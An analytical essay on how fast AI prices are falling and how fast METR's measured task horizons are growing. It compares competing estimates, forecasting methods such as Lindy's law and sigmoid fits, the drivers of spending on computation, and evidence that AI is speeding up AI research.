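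A more important limitation is that Gundlach and colleagues looked only at the cheapest models for each score. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would explain. They reply that many developers aim for speed or for abilities the benchmark does not test. That is reasonable, but it means that threefold progress describes the cheapest models available, not AI models in general. The open-weight method also assumes that open and closed models improve technically at the same pace. If closed models improved faster, some of the price decline attributed to shrinking margins in the table was due to better technology.

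Older evidence suggests that training costs fell at a similar rate. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Hardware and algorithms together therefore cut the cost about 3.8-fold a year. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 training cost, which implies a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

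"Algorithmic progress" covers several kinds of saving. In distillation, a developer trains a small, cheap model to imitate the answers of a large one. A mixture-of-experts model runs only part of itself for each token. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, gives the example of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) at a time, which cuts the computation per token by a factor of 18.

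Newer models can also reach the same score with fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 o4-mini needed 43 million tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. The total cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much, and tracking token prices alone would have made AI seem to be getting more expensive.

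### Why estimates range from 5-fold to 900-fold

Cottier and colleagues found much faster declines than Gundlach and colleagues. Across six benchmarks and many scores, the price fell by 9- to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

The fastest rates in this range come from very short price records. Cottier and colleagues accepted any trend with at least four prices. Matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and $0.12 seven months later, with two other models in between. The price fell 62-fold over that period, but a line fitted to the four prices and extended to a full year gives a fall of about 900-fold. That rate reflects one unusual half-year and shouldn't be expected to last for several years.

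Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower estimates. They measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, including the extra tokens that reasoning models use, whereas Cottier and colleagues compared prices per token and left out reasoning models. Gundlach's data start in April 2024, so they miss the first years of commercial language models, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also cover almost ten times as many models for each benchmark.

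The second reason is doubtful, because Cottier and colleagues found that prices fell faster after January 2024. When they dropped the earlier data, the median annual price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold. The number of models and the choice of scores probably matter more. Both groups found that high scores get cheaper much faster than low ones. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price fell 31-fold a year for the best group of models on GPQA Diamond and only 1.7-fold for the weakest. An average therefore depends heavily on how many recently reached scores it includes, which fits the slowdown with age that Roodman and Bye report.

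Prices fall far more slowly when performance is not held fixed. Du sorted 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers. In the cheapest tier, the price of a token halved every 1.1 years, a fall of 47% a year, whereas Roodman and Bye found a fall of 47% a quarter. In the most expensive tier, an exponential curve explained only 3% of the variation. Du defined the tiers by price, so a model that became cheap enough moved to a lower tier, and the figures cannot show the full decline. They do show that sellers of the best models have not steadily cut their prices. Most of the fall that Altman and Epoch AI describe comes from cheap models getting better.

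### Does AI have a learning curve?

A learning curve relates cost to cumulative production, so anyone who wants to fit one to AI has to decide what the industry produces.

One possible measure of experience is the number of tokens that companies have served to customers. Engineers might learn to waste less computing time as they serve more of them. But a token from a 2022 model and one from a 2026 model are very different products, and a total counts them as equal. Counting the models trained has a similar problem, because a student's experiment and a $100 million project each count as one. Total computation avoids both problems, but it measures companies' input rather than their output.

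No published study appears to have fitted AI prices to any of these measures, but data on computing spending allow a rough calculation for computation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts the growth of that spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If the industry's cumulative computation grows fourfold a year, it doubles twice a year, and a 13-fold fall in price amounts to a 72% fall per doubling. If it grows threefold, the fall is 80% per doubling, compared with the usual figure of 20% for solar panels.

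Any two exponential trends produce a learning rate, by Sahal's identity, so a rate of 72 or 80% should not be taken as a discovery about how AI companies learn. Falling prices also increase use, as Nordhaus warned. Altman wrote that "lower prices lead to much more use" in the same sentence in which he reported the tenfold fall.

A better test would follow a single model, as Wright followed a single type of airplane. If practice made AI cheaper to run, a model's price should fall as its developer serves more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a company changing the price of a proprietary model. Cottier and colleagues recorded an earlier case, in which the price of GPT-3 dropped from $60 to $20 per million tokens within ten months of its full release. Constant prices do not rule out learning, since companies may well learn to run their models more cheaply and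 keep the savings. But they do mean that the steep fall in the price of a given score comes mainly from replacing one model with another, which looks more like the succession of memory chips than the production of the B-17.

Experience may carry over between generations more easily in AI than in the memory chips Irwin and Klenow studied, because distillation uses one model's output to train a cheaper one. But the quality of that output matters more than how much of it customers have bought.

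Larger sales can also lower the cost of each answer without any learning. If a model costs $100 million to train and answers a billion questions, training adds 10 cents to the cost of each answer. At ten billion questions, it adds 1 cent. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) calls this a cost-accounting effect because it occurs even if the technology does not change. Processing many customers' requests together on the same chip also saves money. Both savings are economies of scale, but an analyst who plotted cost against total use would count them as learning.

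### Scaling laws

AI researchers do have a well-known power law of their own, and people easily confuse it with Wright's. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes scaling laws as predictable relationships between a model's performance and the amount of computation, the size of the model and the amount of data. For computation, the simplest form is

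error = a · C^(−α)

where C is the computation used to train one model, and a and α are constants. If α were 0.1, ten times as much computation would cut the error by 21%, and halving the error would take about a thousand times as much.

The scaling-law formula looks like Wright's, but it describes a choice that a developer faces at a single point in time. A developer with more money can train a larger model immediately and get a lower error, without waiting for anybody to gain experience. This makes a better product at a higher cost, whereas Wright's law describes the same product getting cheaper. If scaling laws were the only factor, the price of a given score would fall only through cheaper hardware. It also falls because algorithmic progress lowers the entire curve, so a developer next year needs less computation to reach the same error.

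Altman's first observation is a scaling law under which a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The tenfold yearly fall in price is a separate observation, and neither implies the other.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* explains why such different processes produce the same shape. In its model, a learner meets one situation after another, and its skill is the probability that it has already mastered the next one. If there are K equally common situations, the share not mastered after t attempts is about e^(−t/K), an exponential decline. If a few situations are common and a great many are rare, the learner masters the common ones early but keeps meeting unfamiliar rare ones, so its errors decline as a power law. The shape depends mainly on the task, whether the learner is a factory crew or a neural network. A power law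 in training is therefore no reason to expect one in the industry's costs.

### Subsidies, benchmarks and rising bills

Lehr objected to the Epoch AI figures because AI companies sell at a loss, so investors fund part of the fall in price. But a subsidy can keep pushing the price down only if it grows each year. Suppose a company charged its full cost three years ago and now charges a tenth of it. If its price fell 13-fold a year, it fell about 2,200-fold in total, so the cost must have fallen about 220-fold, or sixfold a year. Even with a subsidy this extreme, the cost would have fallen much faster than that of chips or batteries.

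The open-weight figures also count against the objection, because a company that only hosts another company's model has less reason to sell it at a loss, though some hosts have investors who could cover losses. Cottier and colleagues found no clear evidence that sellers had accepted lower profits. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* nonetheless treats the price cuts as a sign of both stronger competition and greater efficiency.

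Du attributes more of the fall in price to competition. OpenAI's share of the market fell from 65% to 34% in three years, and early in 2025 DeepSeek offered a reasoning model for $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power, since nobody could profitably charge $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. The argument holds only if DeepSeek was making a profit, which Du does not show. If margins were shrinking 2.5-fold a year, as the AIME figures suggest, a company that began by charging ten times its cost would be selling at cost after two and a half years, so shrinking margins could not keep lowering prices for long.

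Benchmarks are a more serious problem. Cottier and colleagues warn that developers may accidentally train models on the test questions or prepare them for a particular test, and that this seems more common since 2024. According to Epoch AI, small distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and are more brittle in other uses. If a cheap model matches an older, larger one on GPQA Diamond but is less useful at work, buyers are paying less for a worse product. Nobody has measured how much of the yearly fall in price this explains.

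In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader named Mira argued that real work needs repeated attempts, checks and often a person's approval, and that those costs should fall much more slowly than the price of a benchmark score. Suppose a task needs $10 of AI and $10 of human checking. After a 13-fold fall in the price of AI, the task costs $10.77, down 46%. A second 13-fold fall brings it to $10.06, only 7% lower. The cost of human checking sets a floor, as the price of coal did for electricity, unless AI gets good enough to need less checking.

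Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. These rates are rough because they are based on only five to seven record-holders per benchmark. The cost of the best model can rise even as the price of achieving a fixed score falls. If the price of a given amount of AI output falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much output, the best result becomes ten times as expensive.

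Part of the rise in benchmark scores comes from spending more to run the models, not from better technology. When Gundlach and colleagues held running costs constant, the best-value models improved only about half as fast on GPQA Diamond. The difference was smaller for mathematics and software. A buyer who always wants the best model therefore faces a rising bill, even though last year's performance now costs a small fraction of what it did then.

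The philosopher Toby Ord expects the burden to persist, because companies pay for every use of a reasoning model and cannot spread that cost over more customers as they can with the cost of training. Epoch AI replies that each high price is temporary. If prices fall tenfold each year, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Both can be right, since new tasks may keep arriving at high prices as the old ones get cheaper. Epoch AI also thinks the fall might slow, because a model below some minimum size probably cannot do demanding work, however well its developer trains it.

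### Five years ahead from three years of data

If the price of achieving a given score kept falling 13-fold a year for five years, it would drop by a factor of about 370,000. Three years of data provide little support for such a forecast. Under Farmer and Lafond's error formula, a five-year forecast based on three past yearly changes has a standard deviation of √(5 + 25/3) × K, or about 3.65K, where K is the volatility of the yearly changes.

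Nobody has published a value of K for AI prices, so the table uses the values for memory chips and DNA sequencing. The sequencing value may be closer to the true value for AI, since fast-improving technologies tend to be the most volatile.

| Assumed volatility | Error factor after five years | One-standard-deviation range for the fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| As for memory chips (0.38) | 4 | 93,000-fold to 1.5 million-fold |
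| As for DNA sequencing (0.83) | 21 | 18,000-fold to 7.7 million-fold |

The short record accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variance. Splitting the three years into twelve quarters does not help, because the larger number of steps exactly offsets the smaller change in each. Assuming costs as volatile as those of sequencing, twenty years of data would reduce the error factor from 21 to 8.

The formula also assumes that the average rate stays the same, but for any single score it has not. Roodman and Bye found that after two years the price falls 32% a quarter. At that rate, five more years would cut the price about 2,200-fold, far below even the wider range in the table. A $100 task would still end up costing less than five cents, but a company that used the average to plan its computing budget would be wrong by a factor of more than 150.

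## Forecasting AI capability by extending a trend

Falling prices make existing AI abilities cheaper, but a forecaster can't use them to predict which abilities will come next. Many people instead extend a chart made by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In March 2025, METR (2025) announced a kind of "Moore's Law for AI agents", in which the length of the tasks that AI could complete doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Twenty months later, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

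When applied to METR's trend, the name "Moore's Law" refers to the shape of the curve, a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The trend involves neither production figures nor an industry timetable.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of the successful attempts. AI agents then try each task six times. For each model, METR fits the curve

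P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a four-hour one.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects some common misreadings of the time horizon. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, and agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an experienced employee would often need less time. A two-hour horizon also does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always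 succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A simple model shows how steady gains in reliability could produce exponential growth in the horizon. If a task is a chain of n steps and the AI fails at each step with probability q, it completes the task with probability (1 − q)^n, which drops to a half when n is about 0.69/q. A 2% failure rate gives a horizon of 34 steps, and a 1% rate gives 69, so halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. GPT-5's results don't fit this model well, because an AI with even odds of completing a task would fail six times in a row less than 2% of the time. Some tasks evidently require something that GPT-5 cannot do at all. The model also doesn't explain why the failure rate should keep halving at regular intervals.

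### From seven months to 3.6

In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and retested 14 models. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for both sets.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revised figure for the whole period still uses the original estimates for the oldest models.

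The starting year makes the largest difference. On the original tasks, a fit that begins in 2024 gives a doubling time of 109 days, or 3.6 months, so a forecaster could have obtained the November 2026 figure from data that ended a year earlier. Much of the apparent change from seven months to 3.6 may come from leaving out the slower early years rather than from a new acceleration in 2026. The speed-up was already visible in August 2025, when *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

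The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the revised set of tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth, although the models were largely the same. It lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

Errors in the human times have less effect on the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grew with task length would change the slope. Such an error is hard to exclude because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours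 or more and estimated the rest.

Moore's law changed pace too, but Moore could identify which source of growth was running out. No comparable breakdown exists for METR's trend, and any long forecast depends mostly on which of its two rates is used. Over five years, a seven-month doubling time gives 380-fold growth, while a 3.6-month doubling time gives 104,000-fold growth. These results differ by a factor of about 270, far more than the 21-fold error factor for a five-year forecast of a price as volatile as DNA sequencing's.

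The slower trend, in which horizons double every seven months, has already produced one prediction that was too low. It implied that the best model's horizon would grow from about an hour in March 2025 to about seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, although on new and harder tasks. AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, last updated in March 2026, extends the seven-month trend to eight hours in 2027, although it also reports agents completing tasks of more than fourteen hours.

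Some forecasters have also expected too much. Greenblatt thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached just over a quarter of that. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast that came closer. The forecast, made when the record was about five hours, was 24 hours for the end of 2026, and it was soon abandoned as too low.

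### What counts as twice as capable

Moore could count transistors, but AI capability has no comparable unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about exponential improvement need a scale on which each step represents the same amount of progress, just as each degree on a thermometer represents the same change in temperature, and that no measure of AI provides one.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the best score on its index of benchmark results has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning had gained 6 points a year. The same technology therefore improves linearly on one scale and exponentially on another. Both measures show a speed-up, but even the shape of the curve, the least that a "Moore's law for X" can carry over, depends on the choice of scale.

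A doubling of the horizon may also mean different things at different lengths. AI Digest suggests that the skills needed for a one-week and a two-week task may differ more than those needed for a one-year and a two-year task. Later doublings would then be easier than earlier ones. The estimated horizons also depend on the statistical model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits METR's data with a model that predicts task success better overall and gives different horizons.

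The main practical uncertainty is whether progress on METR's tasks extends to ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Automatic checks make it easy to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from the attempts that score well.

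AI's performance has lagged on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, as Kinniment and colleagues also found, but they may not be improving on those tasks as fast as METR's chart shows.

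In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted models' benchmark scores into METR-style horizons at 80% reliability and compared them with horizons from research work inside OpenAI and Google. The converted figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Those ratios depend on the conversion and on how each company defines a task, but neither alone is likely to explain a difference this large. Naam also found that the gap was widening, which matters more for forecasts than its size, since a constant gap would only delay the trend.

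### What the release date stands for

METR plots each model's time horizon against its release date, but the passage of time alone does not improve AI. Later models were also developed with more computation, money, research staff and data. Epoch AI tracks several of these inputs.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computation used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold |
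| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5-fold |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |

Multiplying the annual growth in spending by the annual growth in performance per dollar gives about 5.2-fold, close to the growth in training computation. Spending accounts for about three-quarters of this combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Chips have recently improved faster than the 30% a year Epoch AI had estimated, but they still contribute much less than larger budgets.

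By Sahal's identity, steady growth in any of these inputs could produce METR's straight line. But training computation alone cannot explain the speed-up, because it grew about fivefold a year throughout, while the horizon's doubling time roughly halved.

One explanation is that developers moved more of their computation into reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning's share of a training budget rises from 1% to 50%, spending on it grows 50-fold on top of the growth in the budget, but that can happen only once. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would take up a sizable share of spending. By November 2026, METR's estimate showed no slowdown.

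The next table illustrates what might happen if training budgets stopped growing while chips kept improving by 49% a year. It assumes that the horizon is a power law in computation, or in computation multiplied by algorithmic progress, and that algorithmic progress has been threefold a year. Each row starts from a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Assumption | Doubling time after budgets stop growing |
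|---|---|
| Only computation matters | 14.5 months |
| Algorithms matter too and slow to half their pace | 10 months |
| Algorithms matter too and keep their pace | 6.5 months |

The middle case is plausible because researchers need computation to test new algorithms. The horizon still grows exponentially under any of these assumptions, but a forecast based only on dates would be wrong within a year or two.

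Training budgets can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $43 billion after three years and $525 billion after five. The supply of chips sets another limit. Suppose the largest training run uses 2% of a year's new computing power. If the run grows fivefold a year and supply grows 2.5-fold, the run's share doubles every year and reaches 64% after five years.

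Growth in supply has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023. The horizon's growth has not, perhaps because developers can train larger models for a while by using more of the chips they already have. Construction gives some warning of near-term changes. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so much of the computing power for 2028 is already under construction or on order. Epoch AI expects the main trends to continue through 2030.

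In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) likewise regard computing trends and investment as useful predictive signals. They add that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show which methods are reliable.

### A forecast that flattened too soon

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data fit a flattening curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025 and found that the curve's inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, fell on 6 June 2025.

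A sigmoid of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of roughly one and a half to two hours, so the curve implied a ceiling of three to four hours. METR had already published an estimate of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but the paper's data did not include that model. The next model after the analysis was far above the curve, and by March the longest estimated horizon exceeded fourteen hours.

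How Ge and colleagues fitted the curve helps explain the mistake. They minimized errors in the horizon itself, so a 30-minute miss counted the same for a model with a three-hour horizon as for one with a one-hour horizon. METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling equal weight. On Ge and colleagues' measure, the sigmoid's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two methods minimize different errors. METR also cautions that the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

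Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model with a better rationale. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for an AI model's basic abilities and one for its reasoning. The first sigmoid passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to pass its own in June 2026. Until about July 2026 the combined model gives nearly the same forecast as METR's exponential, so it was not refuted when the simpler curve failed early in the year. After that, it allows at most about one more doubling from reasoning. The 27-hour result and the absence of any slowdown in November count against it, although METR's change of tasks prevents a clean test.

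The second model correctly shows that, as with any succession of S-curves, the trend can last only if developers keep adding new technologies as the old ones level off. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, and did not offer a rigorous forecast of their own. Their curve failed, but their point about fragility still holds, because forecasts from the seven-month trend also failed, in the opposite direction.

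### How long should an unexplained trend last?

The blogger Scott Alexander ranks the Wharton paper first in a list of trends that forecasters wrongly expected to flatten. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he argues that every exponential must end, but seldom just when someone is analysing it. He says forecasters should model the process if they understand it, and otherwise apply Lindy's law, the rule that a process will typically continue for about as long as it already has.

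The reasoning assumes that we observe the process at a random point in its life. If it has lasted a years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

P = a / (a + t)

If the chance that a trend lasts t more years is a/(a + t), where a is its current age in years, then a trend has a one-half chance of lasting as long again as it already has. Alexander counts seven years from 2019, so the chance that the trend lasts two more years is 7/9, or about 78%, and the chance that it ends sooner is about 22%.

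The answer depends on the starting date. Alexander's rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's trend sped up around 2024. At the end of 2026, counting from 2019 gives a 20% chance of another change within two years, counting from the start of 2024 gives 40%, and counting from the first reasoning models, in September 2024, gives 47%. These figures cover changes in either direction, including another speed-up, like the last change, so they are not the chances that progress will slow.

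Alexander's examples are also one-sided. He cites United Nations projections of birth rates and official forecasts of solar power, both of which repeatedly predicted a levelling-off that did not happen. Progress did level off in genome sequencing after 2012 and hard disks after 2010, as it did with the airspeed record, which Alexander himself mentions. People also tend to notice a trend when it is spectacular, so they are not observing it at a random point in its course.

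A larger difficulty is that some of the inputs to AI progress are known, and Lindy's law doesn't take them into account. It gives even odds that the trend will continue for another seven years. If that required training budgets to keep growing 3.5-fold a year, they would grow about 6,400-fold over that period, turning a $1 billion training run into a $6.4 trillion one. Either the trend will slow long before then, or something other than spending will have to sustain it.

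The inputs support Alexander's conclusion for the next year or two, because companies are already building the data centers, but they are strong evidence against simply extending the trend for seven years. Lindy's law is a reasonable default for someone who knows only a trend's age, and a useful answer to people who predict an imminent plateau without giving a cause. It should carry little weight when figures on budgets and chips are available.

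### Rivalry or coordination

Coordination could sustain the growth in those inputs, as it may have done for a time in the chip industry. AI shows two of the four signs of coordination fairly clearly.

Suppliers and developers invest well ahead of demand. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that one Meta plans by January 2028 would have the power of 3.7 million. Whoever starts such a project has to guess what models will need two years later. Scaling laws make the guess easier because a developer can estimate how much a larger training run would improve a model before paying for the run.

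Falling behind is also costly, because the price of a given level of performance drops so quickly that a company with last year's model soon has to sell it cheaply.

The evidence for a shared, dated target is much weaker. Nvidia announces new chip generations years in advance, which gives data-center builders dates to plan around, but those are one supplier's product plans. No public roadmap appears to set out what AI models should be able to do each year and what each supplier must deliver. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* likewise found no cadence that the whole field accepts.

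Rival AI developers do not appear to pool much research on making models more capable. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, works on safety. Ideas still spread through published papers, open-weight models and people who change jobs, but this is more like the spillovers between memory-chip makers than like Sematech.

The chip roadmaps openly listed the industry's unsolved problems, but AI companies are more guarded. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

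Forecasts may still affect progress without a formal plan. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely researchers, engineers and businesspeople share METR's chart. If the chart persuades investors to fund larger data centers, developers get more computing power, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. Sarma and colleagues list this feedback as a limitation of current forecasting methods, because a forecast that changes its own outcome is hard to test.

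METR's chart can explain only part of the speed-up, because METR published it in March 2025, after the speed-up had begun. Training computation had been growing fivefold a year since 2020. Scaling laws are older and probably mattered more to investors. But a company that believes in scaling laws has reason to spend heavily whatever its rivals do, and more reason if it fears that they will get ahead. Rivalry therefore explains most of this spending, even without a shared timetable.

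Chip makers and their suppliers depended on one another, but AI developers do not need one another's models. If one developer cut its budget in a downturn, a competitor might keep spending to take the lead. Each developer does need chips, electricity and data centers to be ready at the same time, but it can arrange that through contracts with its suppliers. Developers that rely on the same suppliers and investors could also slow down at once, and they have no shared roadmap to keep them on schedule.

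Sarma and colleagues suggest a different kind of coordination, using common measures of how much AI research AI is doing, because companies may be reluctant to publish such figures on their own.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI could also accelerate its own progress by doing AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

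The evidence that AI progress has sped up is stronger than the evidence for why. A central piece of public evidence is a 1.9-fold acceleration in an index of Anthropic's benchmark scores. METR cited no decisive evidence of what caused it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Anthropic was also using more computation each year, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz concedes that public models alone could suggest a single jump with no other change of pace. The case for a lasting acceleration relies on models that Anthropic has not released.

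*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) gives more direct, experimental evidence on a much narrower question. In this pilot, participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes it likely that the model caused the difference, at least on this task.

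But speeding up some tasks speeds up a whole research programme by a smaller factor. If such tasks took up half of researchers' time and the rest stayed the same, a 1.8-fold gain on them would make the whole programme only about 1.3 times faster. The 1.8-fold gain is also measured against an older AI model, so the total gain over working without AI could be larger.

Chips are a precedent for technology that helps to improve itself. Engineers have long used computers to lay out and check new chips, because nobody could arrange millions of transistors by hand. Each generation of chips made computers faster, which helped engineers design the next generation, but the growth of chip density did not keep accelerating.

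Whether such a feedback accelerates progress depends on how much more research each doubling requires than the last and how much each doubling speeds up research. The estimate by Bloom and colleagues implies that each doubling of chip density took about 15% more researchers than the last. That figure already includes whatever help the researchers got from better computers. Better computers did help, but the problems became harder faster than the tools improved, and companies hired more researchers to make up the difference.

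Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes four months, and each doubling requires 15% more research than the one before. If each doubling speeds up research by 10%, the time per doubling rises to 6.2 months after ten doublings. If each speeds it up by 30%, the time falls to 1.2 months after ten doublings, and capability would double infinitely many times within three years. Some limit, such as a shortage of chips, would have to prevent that.

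AI has a better chance than chip-design software of reaching the faster case. Design software took over particular steps, while AI agents can write code, run experiments and interpret the results. A better algorithm can also go into use without a new factory. But AI research needs computation for its experiments, and a data center would still take about two years to build even with better AI research assistants. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

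METR's estimate for public models does not yet clearly show this feedback, since its doubling time of 3.6 months matches the estimate from the original tasks for models since 2024. If the acceleration inside Anthropic lasts and other developers share it, the doubling time should fall toward two months as the newer models reach the public. If it kept falling while training budgets grew more slowly, that would be much stronger evidence of this feedback.
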